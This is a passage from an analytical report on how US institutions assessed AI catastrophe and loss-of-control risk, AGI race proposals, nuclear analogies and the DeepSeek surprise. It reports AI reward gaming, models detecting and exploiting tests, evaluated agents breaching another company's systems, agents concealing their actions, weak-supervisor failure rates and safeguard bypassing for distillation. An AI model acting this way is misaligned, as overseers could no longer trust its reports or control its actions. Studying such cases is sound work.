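### AI as an amplifier

Willis and colleagues thought AI differed in kind from the other five hazards because it has no physical effect of its own. An asteroid destroys a city by hitting it, whereas AI has to act through something else, so they compared it to petrol on a fire. Malicious people can use AI to bring about a catastrophe, or AI can influence an important system in ways that conflict with human goals.

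To show how the second could happen, they described a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues. The researchers rewarded a robot hand whenever a human observer judged that it had grabbed a ball. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like grabbing and earned the reward. The same gap between what people want and what they measure could do more damage in a power grid or a financial market.

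In the nuclear case, the assessment considered an AI system launching a weapon by itself the least likely path. It expressed more concern about a faulty system that wrongly reports an attack to a leader, or a government that trusts its sensors and AI enough to attempt a disarming first strike. For pandemics, it noted that AI can suggest dangerous molecules but that someone still has to make them. It found inadequate evidence that AI's added effect would amount to a global catastrophe within 30 years.

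They were more dismissive of an AI takeover. They wrote that its likelihood over a century was unknowable, but that there was "no compelling evidence" that it could occur in the next 30 years, and that such scenarios remained "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles". They reasonably asked what exactly a superhuman system would have to do in the world to cause a catastrophe. But the support for the 30-year claim is thin. Its footnote cites an article on AI consciousness and a paper that questions whether language models really acquire new abilities in sudden jumps, yet a system could escape control without being conscious and could become dangerous gradually.

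An assumption about slow progress may have influenced this judgement. NISO's *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)* (2024) summarises another April 2024 report from the same RAND centre, which predicted that AI would very likely still be "narrow" after ten years. Willis and colleagues also classed existing systems as narrow, meaning confined to one domain, although their chapter mentions ChatGPT working in two, writing malware and helping a lawyer with a court brief.

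The difference between the two reports affected emergency planning. Harris and colleagues wanted the government to write contingency plans for AI emergencies. Willis and colleagues listed ways to prevent harm, including human oversight, the ability to roll a system back and even a pause in development. But they marked response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because the possible paths to disaster were too vague to plan for. As a result, FEMA, which handles response and recovery, got little it could use on AI from an assessment meant to improve its plans.

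### What interviews and literature reviews can establish

Interviews are the better way to learn what happens inside a laboratory. An employee may describe lax security or a neglected safety test months before anyone publishes it, if anyone ever does. But outsiders cannot check an anonymous account, and a firm that finds interviewees partly through its own contacts may hear mostly from people who share its concerns. Laboratory staff also have no special knowledge of how a power company, an army or a government would react to an AI failure, and the size of any catastrophe depends heavily on those reactions.

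Another team could check RAND's conclusions, and dispute them, by running the same searches and reading the same papers. Nobody can check two hundred private conversations this way. Readers can also see that the evidence on AI is poorer than the evidence on asteroids. However, RAND's method can only find what researchers have published, and for AI that record lags badly. The most recent survey of machine-learning researchers that Willis and colleagues discussed dates from 2022. Even if a review like this establishes that the public evidence is thin, the danger could still be large.

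Some of the gap was real and persisted. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) still found a "notable lack" of step-by-step accounts of how present systems could come to threaten humanity. The Federation of American Scientists later tried a formula familiar to security officials, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. The formula suits misuse well but is harder to apply to loss of control, because "threat" normally means an actor with intentions, and whether an AI system has intentions is disputed.

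A third method is to ask many experts for probabilities in a structured way. In a Delphi study, participants give their estimates, see how the group answered, and can then revise them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged each risk more than 5 percent likely to cause a catastrophe, and 18 of them more than 10 percent likely. According to the researchers' summary, *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts took part and their estimates covered a five-year period.

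If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be about 85 percent. The risks overlap, so the combined probability is lower. The estimates also depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe, which includes a financial loss of $100 billion even if nobody dies. Such a loss is far less severe than the extinction that Harris and colleagues feared, and it could fall well short of the setback to civilisation that Congress had in mind. The study shows which risks experts consider serious, but it does not remove the RAND team's doubt about whether anyone can estimate them.

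### Loss of control in the assessments of 2026

After the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, governments also set up a regular joint scientific review, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. For *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) worked with over 100 experts and an advisory panel with members from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of those who nominated panel members includes China but not the United States, though American academics and AI companies took part. The report makes no policy recommendations.

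Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability, and treat deliberate misuse separately. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, they hold that systems have become better at working autonomously and that the risk of losing control remains. They also report that safety testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise that they are in a test and exploit loopholes in it. This undermines the kind of evidence the RAND team wanted, because if a model behaves well only when it detects a test, good results provide little information about how it will behave in use.

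The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Harris and colleagues were more worried about waiting. Willis and colleagues recommended planning for a risk once there was adequate evidence of it, though they also wanted more research and strategies that could handle unresolvable uncertainty.

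In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio (2026), in *AI Is at a Turning Point*, described that summer's incidents as a "real-world preview" of losing control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, then examined the breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). According to the panel, people may lose control of a system that has a misaligned goal, can act on it and works in surroundings that do not stop it. The breach met all three conditions. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss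 of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. Bengio also co-chairs this panel, so its agreement with his other work is weaker evidence than agreement from people unconnected to him would be.

The breach makes the phrase "thought exercises" seem dated, at least for the early steps of the scenario. It does not show how such a system would go on to cause a global catastrophe, which was the RAND team's question. Scientists are still working on how to assess that risk, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a separate research priority.

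Much of the public work since 2024 has come from outside the US government, including risk papers by British government scientists. In the United States, RAND has since studied AGI more directly, and a White House task force is due to deliver a report. The task force will have evidence that neither Gladstone nor the RAND team had in 2024, including a real breach.

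## The call for an AGI Manhattan Project and the use of nuclear analogies

In November 2024, eight months after the Gladstone report called for licences to slow AI development, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) urged Congress to start a programme to reach AGI as fast as possible. Congress had created the USCC in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. The commission's twelve members unanimously approved its 2024 annual report, which listed the AGI programme first among 32 recommendations.

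### The recommendation

USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommends that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. In the original Manhattan Project, the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Under the proposal, Congress would authorise and fund multi-year contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill the government's order before anyone else's.

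Neither measure concerns safety. Martina and Tong (2024) noted in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* that the commission gave no specific investment strategy.

The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equals people would meet the first standard but not the second, which is close to what most writers call superintelligence. The difference would matter to whoever ran the project, because the choice of standard determines when the project is finished.

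### Evidence of a Chinese race

The commissioners supported their proposal with a chapter that mostly describes an American lead. According to USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and the United States had more computing power. Industry insiders put Chinese language models at least a year behind American ones, and Alibaba's chairman said two years. Some analysts thought two Chinese models had roughly caught up with GPT-4 by June 2024, but American companies were about to release better ones.

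The chapter also covers Beijing's 2017 plan, which NSCAI had already cited, and its "AI+" initiative, which aims to spread digital technology through the economy. It mentions AGI only in the recommendation. This material is good evidence that China wants to lead in AI, but it doesn't support commissioner Jacob Helberg's claim to Reuters that China is racing to AGI.

The chapter also refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI, a company, "a closed model". These errors don't make the recommendation wrong, but they suggest that the commission, whose staff were mostly analysts of trade and foreign affairs, had little technical help with its most ambitious proposal.

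Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had suggested the idea, defended it in an interview with Axios (2025). He had told the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. This is a reasonable worry, since a secret programme leaves little public evidence and a government that waits for proof may wait too long. But no finding about China could count against this assumption. In the late 1950s, many American officials and politicians similarly assumed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs later showed that it had only a handful.

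Some specialists still reject the premise that China is aiming for AGI. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use rather than to reach AGI. Other analysts read Chinese government documents differently, so the commission may turn out to have been right, although it had not shown this.

### The reports of 2025 and 2026

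None of the ten key recommendations in USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) openly repeats the commission's call for an AGI programme, although the second is classified and concerns competition with China in advanced technology. Kuiken's reasoning reappeared in a recommendation aimed at giving the United States a lead in quantum computing by 2030. The commissioners presumed that China was "actively racing" to build code-breaking quantum computers and was probably hiding its best work.

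Kuiken was vice chair by the time of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), which has a chapter on China's attempt to control the whole AI "stack", from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarises the report's thirty recommendations. It mentions new chip export conditions and security reviews for Chinese open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download) in sensitive American uses, but no AGI programme.

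USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from earlier that year, helps explain the change. It warns that China's open models make AI cheap to deploy in factories, logistics and robotics, which strengthens Chinese industry. On this view, American companies could keep the best models and still lose ground. The commissioners still saw AI as a source of national power, but in public they now put more weight on who uses it than on who reaches AGI first.

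### Why officials reach for nuclear history

The Manhattan Project is one of several nuclear comparisons in use. Defenders of these comparisons can point to similarities in the political situation without claiming that a model resembles a bomb: rivals fear that the other side will get there first, the work needs scarce equipment, and a mistake might be irreversible. Officials can also borrow tested ideas from nuclear history, such as hotlines, inspections and locks on weapons. Governments that deeply distrusted each other still managed to agree on limits. An official who rejected every comparison would have to develop such measures from scratch, possibly during a crisis.

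The main criticism of the nuclear comparison is that people who think of the bomb tend to picture a technology owned by a government, a device with one purpose, and a clear moment of success. None of these fits AI well. The comparison also makes the stakes seem higher, and some people profit from that. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, argued that defence contractors and procurement offices gain from the prospect of a Chinese or Russian victory in a race for superintelligence, just as AI firms gain from promises of abundance. The companies that would have received contracts under the commission's plan had an obvious interest in it.

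Lindsay also put the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero, which is a much bolder claim than the argument about incentives requires.

### The crash programme

People who compare AGI to the first atomic bomb will want a single national project with a great deal of money, first call on materials and strict secrecy. The comparison shaped the commission's proposal. Asked how the government would carry it out, Kuiken told Axios that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme "were all contracts with industry". The commission accordingly recommended contracting powers and did not propose a government laboratory.

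Kuiken was partly right about the history. Companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide ran the plants that made material for the bomb, but the government paid for those plants, owned them and was the only customer. AI companies already have their own data centres, investors and millions of users. Lindsay cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of $3 trillion in American data centre investment by 2029, so private money did not seem scarce. A government project might still add what the market undersupplies, such as security against spies. It could also end the race among American companies, which worried the Gladstone team, and let whoever was in charge slow development.

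The analogy is harder to apply to the project's goal. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had succeeded when a bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. There is no equivalent test for AGI. A model may outperform experts in mathematics and still fail at office work, and even its developers may disagree about whether it is AGI. An official in charge of a race to AGI could therefore declare victory too early or keep racing indefinitely.

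The Manhattan Project is also a warning, because it continued after its original justification had gone. The Americans started it because they feared a German bomb, which was sensible in 1942. In late 1944 Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project went on, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on grounds of conscience.

President Trump adopted the comparison in November 2025, when his order launching the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up science with AI, likened the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But the order set up a shared platform of government data and supercomputers for researchers, not a secret effort to build AGI first.

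### Deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, drew a different lesson from nuclear history and argued against an AGI Manhattan Project. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former NSCAI chair Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that rivals would notice the huge facilities and would not wait for the United States to gain permanent dominance.

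Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected a stand-off that they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state comes close to building superintelligence, its rivals have good reason to sabotage the project, because the state may dominate them if it succeeds and they may also suffer if it loses control of the system. The state can foresee this and holds back. Sabotage could begin with spying and hidden tampering, then escalate to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to missile strikes.

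The reasoning can be put as a rough inequality. A rival has reason to act when

*q* × *p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the project ends in domination or loss of control, *L* is the harm this would do to the rival, *q* is the chance that sabotage prevents it, and *C* is the expected cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues think *L* is so large that the left side is larger even if *p* is modest.

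Critics, including researchers at RAND, have questioned the comparison with mutual destruction. During the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which would have been unmistakable. Under MAIM, a state has to act before its rival succeeds, without knowing how close the rival is. Since no visible test marks the approach of superintelligence, *p* may be little more than a guess. *q* is also doubtful, because a developer can keep copies of the weights elsewhere and resume work after losing a data centre. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also make *C* enormous. A government that fears it will soon be too late to act has an incentive to strike early, so the arrangement could be least stable when a rival seems close to superintelligence.

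A closer precedent is the sabotage of nuclear programmes. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, after which Saddam Hussein expanded a secret weapons programme. The computer worm Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. Sabotage can work for a while, but it may lead the target to continue in secret.

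The best defence of MAIM is that it is partly a prediction that states will sabotage each other's AI projects. If they do, Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to discuss thresholds in advance and build data centres far from cities is useful even if the deterrence turns out to be weak. But it would be dangerous for a government to rely on MAIM as if it were as well tested as the nuclear balance.

### Non-proliferation and secrecy

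Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also wanted to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. They compared advanced chips to the enriched uranium and plutonium in a bomb, and proposed that governments license chip sales and track where the chips are. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* made similar proposals. It called for tracking technology on export-controlled chips. It also called for American firms to stop selling the most powerful chips to countries of concern and instead rent out access through the cloud, where the provider can check who the customer is and report suspicious use.

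The comparison works fairly well for chips because they are physical objects and a single Taiwanese company makes almost all of the most advanced ones. But computing power is easier to move across borders than uranium because customers can rent it remotely. The commission's 2024 chapter describes iFlytek, a Chinese company under American sanctions, renting access to restricted chips, and an Australian firm that set up a cloud service partly for Chinese customers. Renting can therefore be a way around the restrictions, though the commission's later plan also treats it as a method of control. Whether it works as one depends on how well cloud companies know their customers.

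The nuclear comparison fits model weights poorly because anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Chinese companies publish capable models as a business strategy, whereas countries do not usually give away bomb designs. Export controls cannot stop a rival from exporting its own technology. The commission proposed reviews of open-weight models in 2026, but these address a different danger, American dependence on Chinese software.

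Civilian uses also make the nuclear analogy harder to apply to AI. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and kept the right to civilian nuclear power. Inspectors can help enforce the treaty because most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent, while weapons typically need about 90 percent. AI has no comparable scale for separating civilian uses from dangerous ones. The same model can help a chemist develop a medicine or a poison, and its developer may not know which of the two a request is for. Narrow controls on dangerous abilities fit the nuclear model better than broad ones.

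Nuclear law also offers a model for secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. An amendment to the annual defence act borrows from these rules. Similar rules for AI could protect the techniques behind the best models, which may be worth as much to a rival as the weights. They would also cover the work of many university researchers and foreign employees, and would prevent outsiders from checking a company's safety claims.

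Nuclear secrecy delayed other countries and lost the United States some goodwill, but it did not preserve the American monopoly for long. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested a bomb in 1949, sooner than most American analysts expected. Britain had contributed to the Manhattan Project, but Congress cut off British access to further information in 1946, and Britain built its own bomb by 1952.

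### Arms control

If AGI is like a nuclear arsenal, rivals should negotiate limits on it. Cold War history gives some reason to doubt the usual objection that nobody could verify such a treaty, because negotiators then chose limits they could check. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile launchers, which satellites could count. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections to detect them.

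Something similar might be possible for the largest AI training runs. They need enormous data centres that use as much electricity as a city and are visible to satellites. Inspectors could count the chips, but they would find it much harder to tell what the chips are doing, since the same hardware can train a dangerous model or serve millions of chatbot users. A treaty might require chips that record their workload, but each side would worry that the other's inspectors were stealing commercial and military secrets. Once training is over, a much smaller and less visible set of computers can run the finished model.

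The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 may be a more useful comparison than any nuclear treaty. Biology, like AI, has many civilian uses, and a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant. Governments banned biological weapons without agreeing on inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years afterwards. A state could similarly evade a ban on superintelligence if the ban had no means of verification.

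Diplomacy has not gone far enough to test this. According to USCC, China joined the common approach agreed at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and met American officials in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk, but it did not support a US-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI. These contacts resemble the early nuclear talks, which went on for years before producing verifiable limits. The resemblance is a reason to start early, though chips and algorithms change much faster than missiles did.

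### Compton's three in a million

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set off a fusion reaction in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who led part of the bomb project. Hans Bethe soon concluded that such a reaction was practically impossible. A later report by Teller and two colleagues explained that the burning air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion supplied it, so the reaction would stop.

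The famous figure of about three in a million comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been higher than that, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe disputed the story and said there had never been any such probability. The number is therefore better understood as a reported limit on acceptable risk than as a scientific estimate.

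Researchers who worry about AI like the story because the bomb's builders did a safety calculation before the test. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues at MIT proposed that AI companies estimate a "Compton constant", the probability that a race to AGI ends in loss of control. The comparison has also reached national security practitioners, since a 2026 survey takes its name from Compton's problem. The comparison suggests that developers should state in advance what level of risk would make them stop, and that someone independent should check their calculation.

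No one knows how to do this calculation for AI. Bethe could work from measured properties of nitrogen and well-understood physics, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a very capable system will behave. Tegmark's group made a start by studying games in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. When the stronger model was 400 points ahead on the rating scale that chess players use, the supervisor succeeded in about 52 percent of debates but only about 10 percent of tests that involved finding a hidden flaw in code. These figures show how often supervision can fail in a game, but estimating the probability of a catastrophe would require much more than that.

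The median survey estimates that RAND cited, 2 to 5 percent, are thousands of times higher than Compton's reported limit, but they are only opinions. The cases also differ because Compton's colleagues faced a single explosion, whereas AI developers release a series of gradually more capable models, each of which may look only slightly riskier than the last.

The story is still useful as a test of how officials think about loss of control. When Axios asked how the commission had considered that danger, Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" but mainly answered that it would be better for the American government to have AGI than for the Chinese government to have it. That is a good answer to the question of who should own a weapon, but it would not have reassured Compton, because a fire in the atmosphere would have killed everyone regardless of which country started it.

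## DeepSeek and the problem of estimating foreign AI progress

Two months after the USCC called for an AGI programme, a Chinese company gave some support to Michael Kuiken's warning about surprise. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek, a Hangzhou AI developer that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. A few weeks earlier it had released V3, the general-purpose model underlying R1. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Mok judged R1 level with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and V3 level with its GPT-4o, at a small fraction of the price. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value as investors wondered whether good AI needed as many chips as they had assumed.

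### What OpenAI had told the government

Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's ties with military and intelligence officials, described the surprise at a conference that June. According to The Washington Times (2025), she recalled that her team had spoken to senior officials, including some from the National Security Council and the Energy Department, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. The team told them OpenAI believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition, and DeepSeek appeared five months later.

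OpenAI's figure was therefore about right, but Mulligan said nobody at the company had expected a Chinese laboratory to be the first to reproduce its reasoning breakthrough. An official who heard "four to six months" could easily have pictured Google or Anthropic close behind, with China further back. Estimates of the American lead over China varied far more. Even after R1, some people in the industry claimed 18 months, while one American AI executive told congressional investigators that three months was more accurate.

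Meyer (*Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, 2025) thought the new administration was as surprised as investors were. The White House press secretary announced a review of the security implications and blamed President Biden for letting China catch up. That was unfair, because Biden had repeatedly restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, as Axios noted in *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025).

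Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) reports that a week after the release, Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was still asking reporters, "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?" He also relayed someone else's suggestion that China might be lying. Scepticism about the cost was sensible, but government engineers could have tested the model's abilities within days because DeepSeek had published its weights. Warner had access to secret briefings but apparently had no such test to rely on.

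### The case that the surprise was exaggerated

Much of the alarm came from a misunderstanding of DeepSeek's estimate that training V3 cost about $5.6 million. Many people compared this figure with the billions that American companies were spending, but it covered only the final training run, at rental prices for chips. It left out staff, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the hardware.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that V3 performed close to the level of American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was roughly in line with the normal fall in costs. He said the new development was that a Chinese company had been the first to reach that lower cost. Amodei had an interest in saying so, as a competitor and a supporter of chip controls, but his account fits what Mulligan said. DeepSeek may also have had help from OpenAI's models. OpenAI told Congress that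 DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning and use it in training, which is a form of distillation. A company that trains on a leader's outputs can catch up quickly but may still be unable to overtake it.

These points weaken the claim that China had caught up or made chips unimportant. But officials of both parties still said that R1 had astonished them, and that surprise matters for intelligence. If R1 was roughly on trend, analysts had a better chance of predicting it.

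### Collection, analysis or attention

An intelligence agency can fail because it lacks the facts (a failure of collection) or because it has them and draws the wrong conclusion (a failure of analysis). It can also fail because it never assigns anyone to look, or because the warning never reaches someone who can act on it.

Much of the information about DeepSeek was public, so collection was not the main problem. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article, notes that Chinese media had profiled the company in detail since 2023, including its ambition to build AGI. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, also had China's largest scheme for subsidising computing, worth up to 250 million yuan a year. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek several times. In February 2024, DeepSeek published a paper describing the training method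 it later used for R1, and in November, two months before the shock, it let the public try a preview of the model.

Some people in government had noticed DeepSeek, as Pentagon employees reportedly used its chatbot in the autumn of 2024. The Cipher Brief infers from the officials' surprise that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research. This is plausible but not certain, because most intelligence work is secret and an analyst may have written an accurate warning that never reached a senior reader.

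The best explanation is that the agencies paid too little attention. They put most of their effort into traditional threats, and a chatbot from a hedge fund's offshoot did not look like one. Their own rules also made it harder to consult the people best able to judge DeepSeek's papers, who worked at American companies. According to The Cipher Brief, intelligence analysts had to clear "onerous bureaucratic hurdles" before contacting those companies, because the agencies treated such contact as foreign intelligence collection.

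Officials probably made an analytical error too. If they assumed export controls would block Chinese progress, they would have expected Chinese companies to stay well behind. Kuiken offered a better model when he told The Washington Times that "engineers are going to engineer," meaning that people short of chips look for ways to use fewer.

### How to estimate a rival's progress

Suppose an analyst in 2024 had wanted to know how far DeepSeek was behind OpenAI. The obvious starting point is **chips**. The computing used in a training run is

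*C* = *n* × *p* × *u* × *t*

where *n* is the number of chips, *p* the operations each can perform per second, *u* the share of that speed achieved in practice and *t* the running time in seconds. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of a leading chip that Nvidia had modified for sale in China, for about 2.8 million chip-hours in all. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second and a third of full speed, that comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

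The analyst can check this against the model's design. Training takes about six operations per active parameter (a learned number the model uses at a given step) per token (a word or piece of a word). V3 had 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which again gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The agreement makes DeepSeek's account of the final run believable, but this check doesn't cover any failed experiments beforehand.

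Before the release, the analyst would have had only sales records, customs data and reports of smuggling. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 60,000 Nvidia chips, nearly thirty times the number used in the V3 run. A chip count therefore gives an upper limit on what a company could train, and even that limit may be too low if the company rents computing abroad or uses Chinese chips, which don't appear in American suppliers' records.

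**Power and data centres** are easier to observe. Satellite images show construction, cooling equipment and new power lines, while corporate records can identify owners. In June 2025 the intelligence company Strider and SCSP published the addresses, capacity and main backers of 207 Chinese AI data centres, according to The Washington Times. These methods work best for huge training sites. The 2,048 chips used to train V3 needed perhaps three megawatts, about as much as a large hospital, and would not have stood out in an industrial city. Analysts also cannot tell from satellite images whether a data centre is training models or running them for users.

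**Papers** help with efficiency. An algorithm that needs a third of the computing has the same effect as three times the chips, so analysts multiply raw computing by efficiency to get "effective computing". If the frontier's effective computing grows tenfold each year, a rival's lag in years is

*L* = log₁₀(*E*ₗ / *E*ᵣ)

where *E*ₗ is the leader's effective computing and *E*ᵣ the rival's. A rival with a fifth of the leader's computing and equally good algorithms would be about eight months behind. If its algorithms are actually three times as efficient as the leader's, the lag is under three months. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how an analyst could count every chip correctly and still be badly wrong.

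In April 2025 the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich included a list of DeepSeek's papers and technical reports in an appendix to her testimony to Congress, so the material for judging the company's efficiency was easy to find. This evidence is limited because companies choose what to publish. A sudden stop in publication can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

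Staff movements can reveal a new project before it produces anything. Analysts can follow job advertisements, changes of employer and researchers returning from abroad. But those who watch mainly for people trained in the United States will miss home-grown teams. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work.

**Released models** are the best evidence of a foreign company's progress, because analysts can test them directly. But companies release models after a delay and may keep their strongest ones for internal use, so the tests may understate what a company has. They may also overstate its abilities if it trained the model on a leading competitor's outputs or on the test questions.

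A secret programme would leave few of these traces. Analysts would have to look for anomalies, such as chips that no known data centre houses, electricity use with no listed customer, or several good researchers who stop publishing in the same year. Spies and intercepted messages might then explain them. A secret project inside an ordinary company's data centre would be the hardest to detect, because its purchases, staff and electricity use would all have an innocent explanation. A search there that found nothing would be weak evidence that no such project exists.

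### The Soviet bomb estimate of 1949

American analysts had to make a similar estimate at the start of the Cold War. A memorandum the CIA circulated on 20 September 1949 gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet atomic bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union had already tested one on 29 August, ten months before the earliest date and almost four years before the most probable one. An American weather plane flying near the Kamchatka peninsula had also already collected radioactive dust from the explosion, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September.

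The analysts had reason to assume that uranium ore would limit the programme, because a bomb needs material that is hard to get, but they underestimated how much Moscow had. Soviet teams had seized more than a hundred tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany in 1945, and miners in East Germany and Czechoslovakia were supplying much more. An analyst who assumes today that chips limit a Chinese company can make the same mistake by undercounting the chips or overestimating how many the company needs.

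The analysts also started from how long the American project had taken and added time because the Soviet Union was poorer and recovering from war. This ignored how much easier it is to repeat something than to do it first. Soviet scientists knew that a bomb would work, and Klaus Fuchs, a Manhattan Project physicist who spied for them, had given them the plutonium design. Their first bomb closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. DeepSeek likewise knew from o1 that reasoning models worked, and could study the outputs of OpenAI's models.

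Finally, the agencies repeated the same two dates a year after first giving them in the summer of 1948, although little new information had come in to justify their confidence. When evidence is this thin, it is more honest to give a wider range and state the chance that the event has already happened.

The comparison with the Soviet bomb is limited because AI progress can be easier to hide. A nuclear test scatters debris that other countries can collect, which is how the Americans learned of the Soviet bomb within weeks. A publicly released model also provides evidence of progress, but a company can finish a powerful model and use it privately without any visible event. Past errors have also run in both directions. Many officials underestimated the Soviet bomb and then overestimated Soviet missiles a few years later, so the DeepSeek surprise does not justify simply adding a few months to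 every estimate of Chinese progress.

### AI in the Annual Threat Assessments

The Annual Threat Assessment is the best public record of what American intelligence agencies think about foreign AI. The law requires them to give it to Congress. Analysts from across the agencies contribute, and each edition focuses mainly on the coming year.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) described AI as moving "into its industrial age", with large economic gains for some and side effects such as deepfakes, computer viruses and new chemical weapons. The Chinese applications it listed were smart cities, mass surveillance, drug discovery and intelligent weapons. The analysts called Chinese firms world leaders in image and voice recognition, but expected China to struggle to make the most advanced chips in quantity. These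 passages do not mention Chinese language models, although DeepSeek had been publishing them since late 2023, so readers would have learned little about how well Chinese AI might soon reason.

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2025) used information up to 18 March, two months after R1's release. It noted a boom in Chinese generative AI and described China's national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. Much of its discussion of AI still concerned applications, including Russia's use of AI against drones.

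In March 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gave AI its own passage in a chapter on technology, ahead of those on armed conflict, space and cyberattacks. The agencies called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor". They wrote that leadership in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage, and that China is spreading AI through its economy and abroad at scale. They treated AI mainly as an asset, but also briefly used the hazard frame, calling it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines". They did not explain how people might lose control, and said only that engineers should reduce the risks of autonomy before AI is widely deployed in defence or intelligence.

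Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) observed that AI's role in election interference and disinformation, prominent in 2024, had almost vanished from the report. The Trump administration had meanwhile dismantled much of the government's work against disinformation. A change between editions may therefore not reflect a change in the threat.

None of the three AI passages mentions AGI or estimates how many months China is behind. The one-year focus explains only part of this, because in the 2026 edition the agencies projected foreign missile numbers to 2035 and gave several paragraphs to a code-breaking quantum computer that no country has built. They were willing to discuss a distant or hypothetical technology when they could say what it would do. AGI has no agreed definition, and the agencies may also disagree about it or prefer to discuss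 it in secret.

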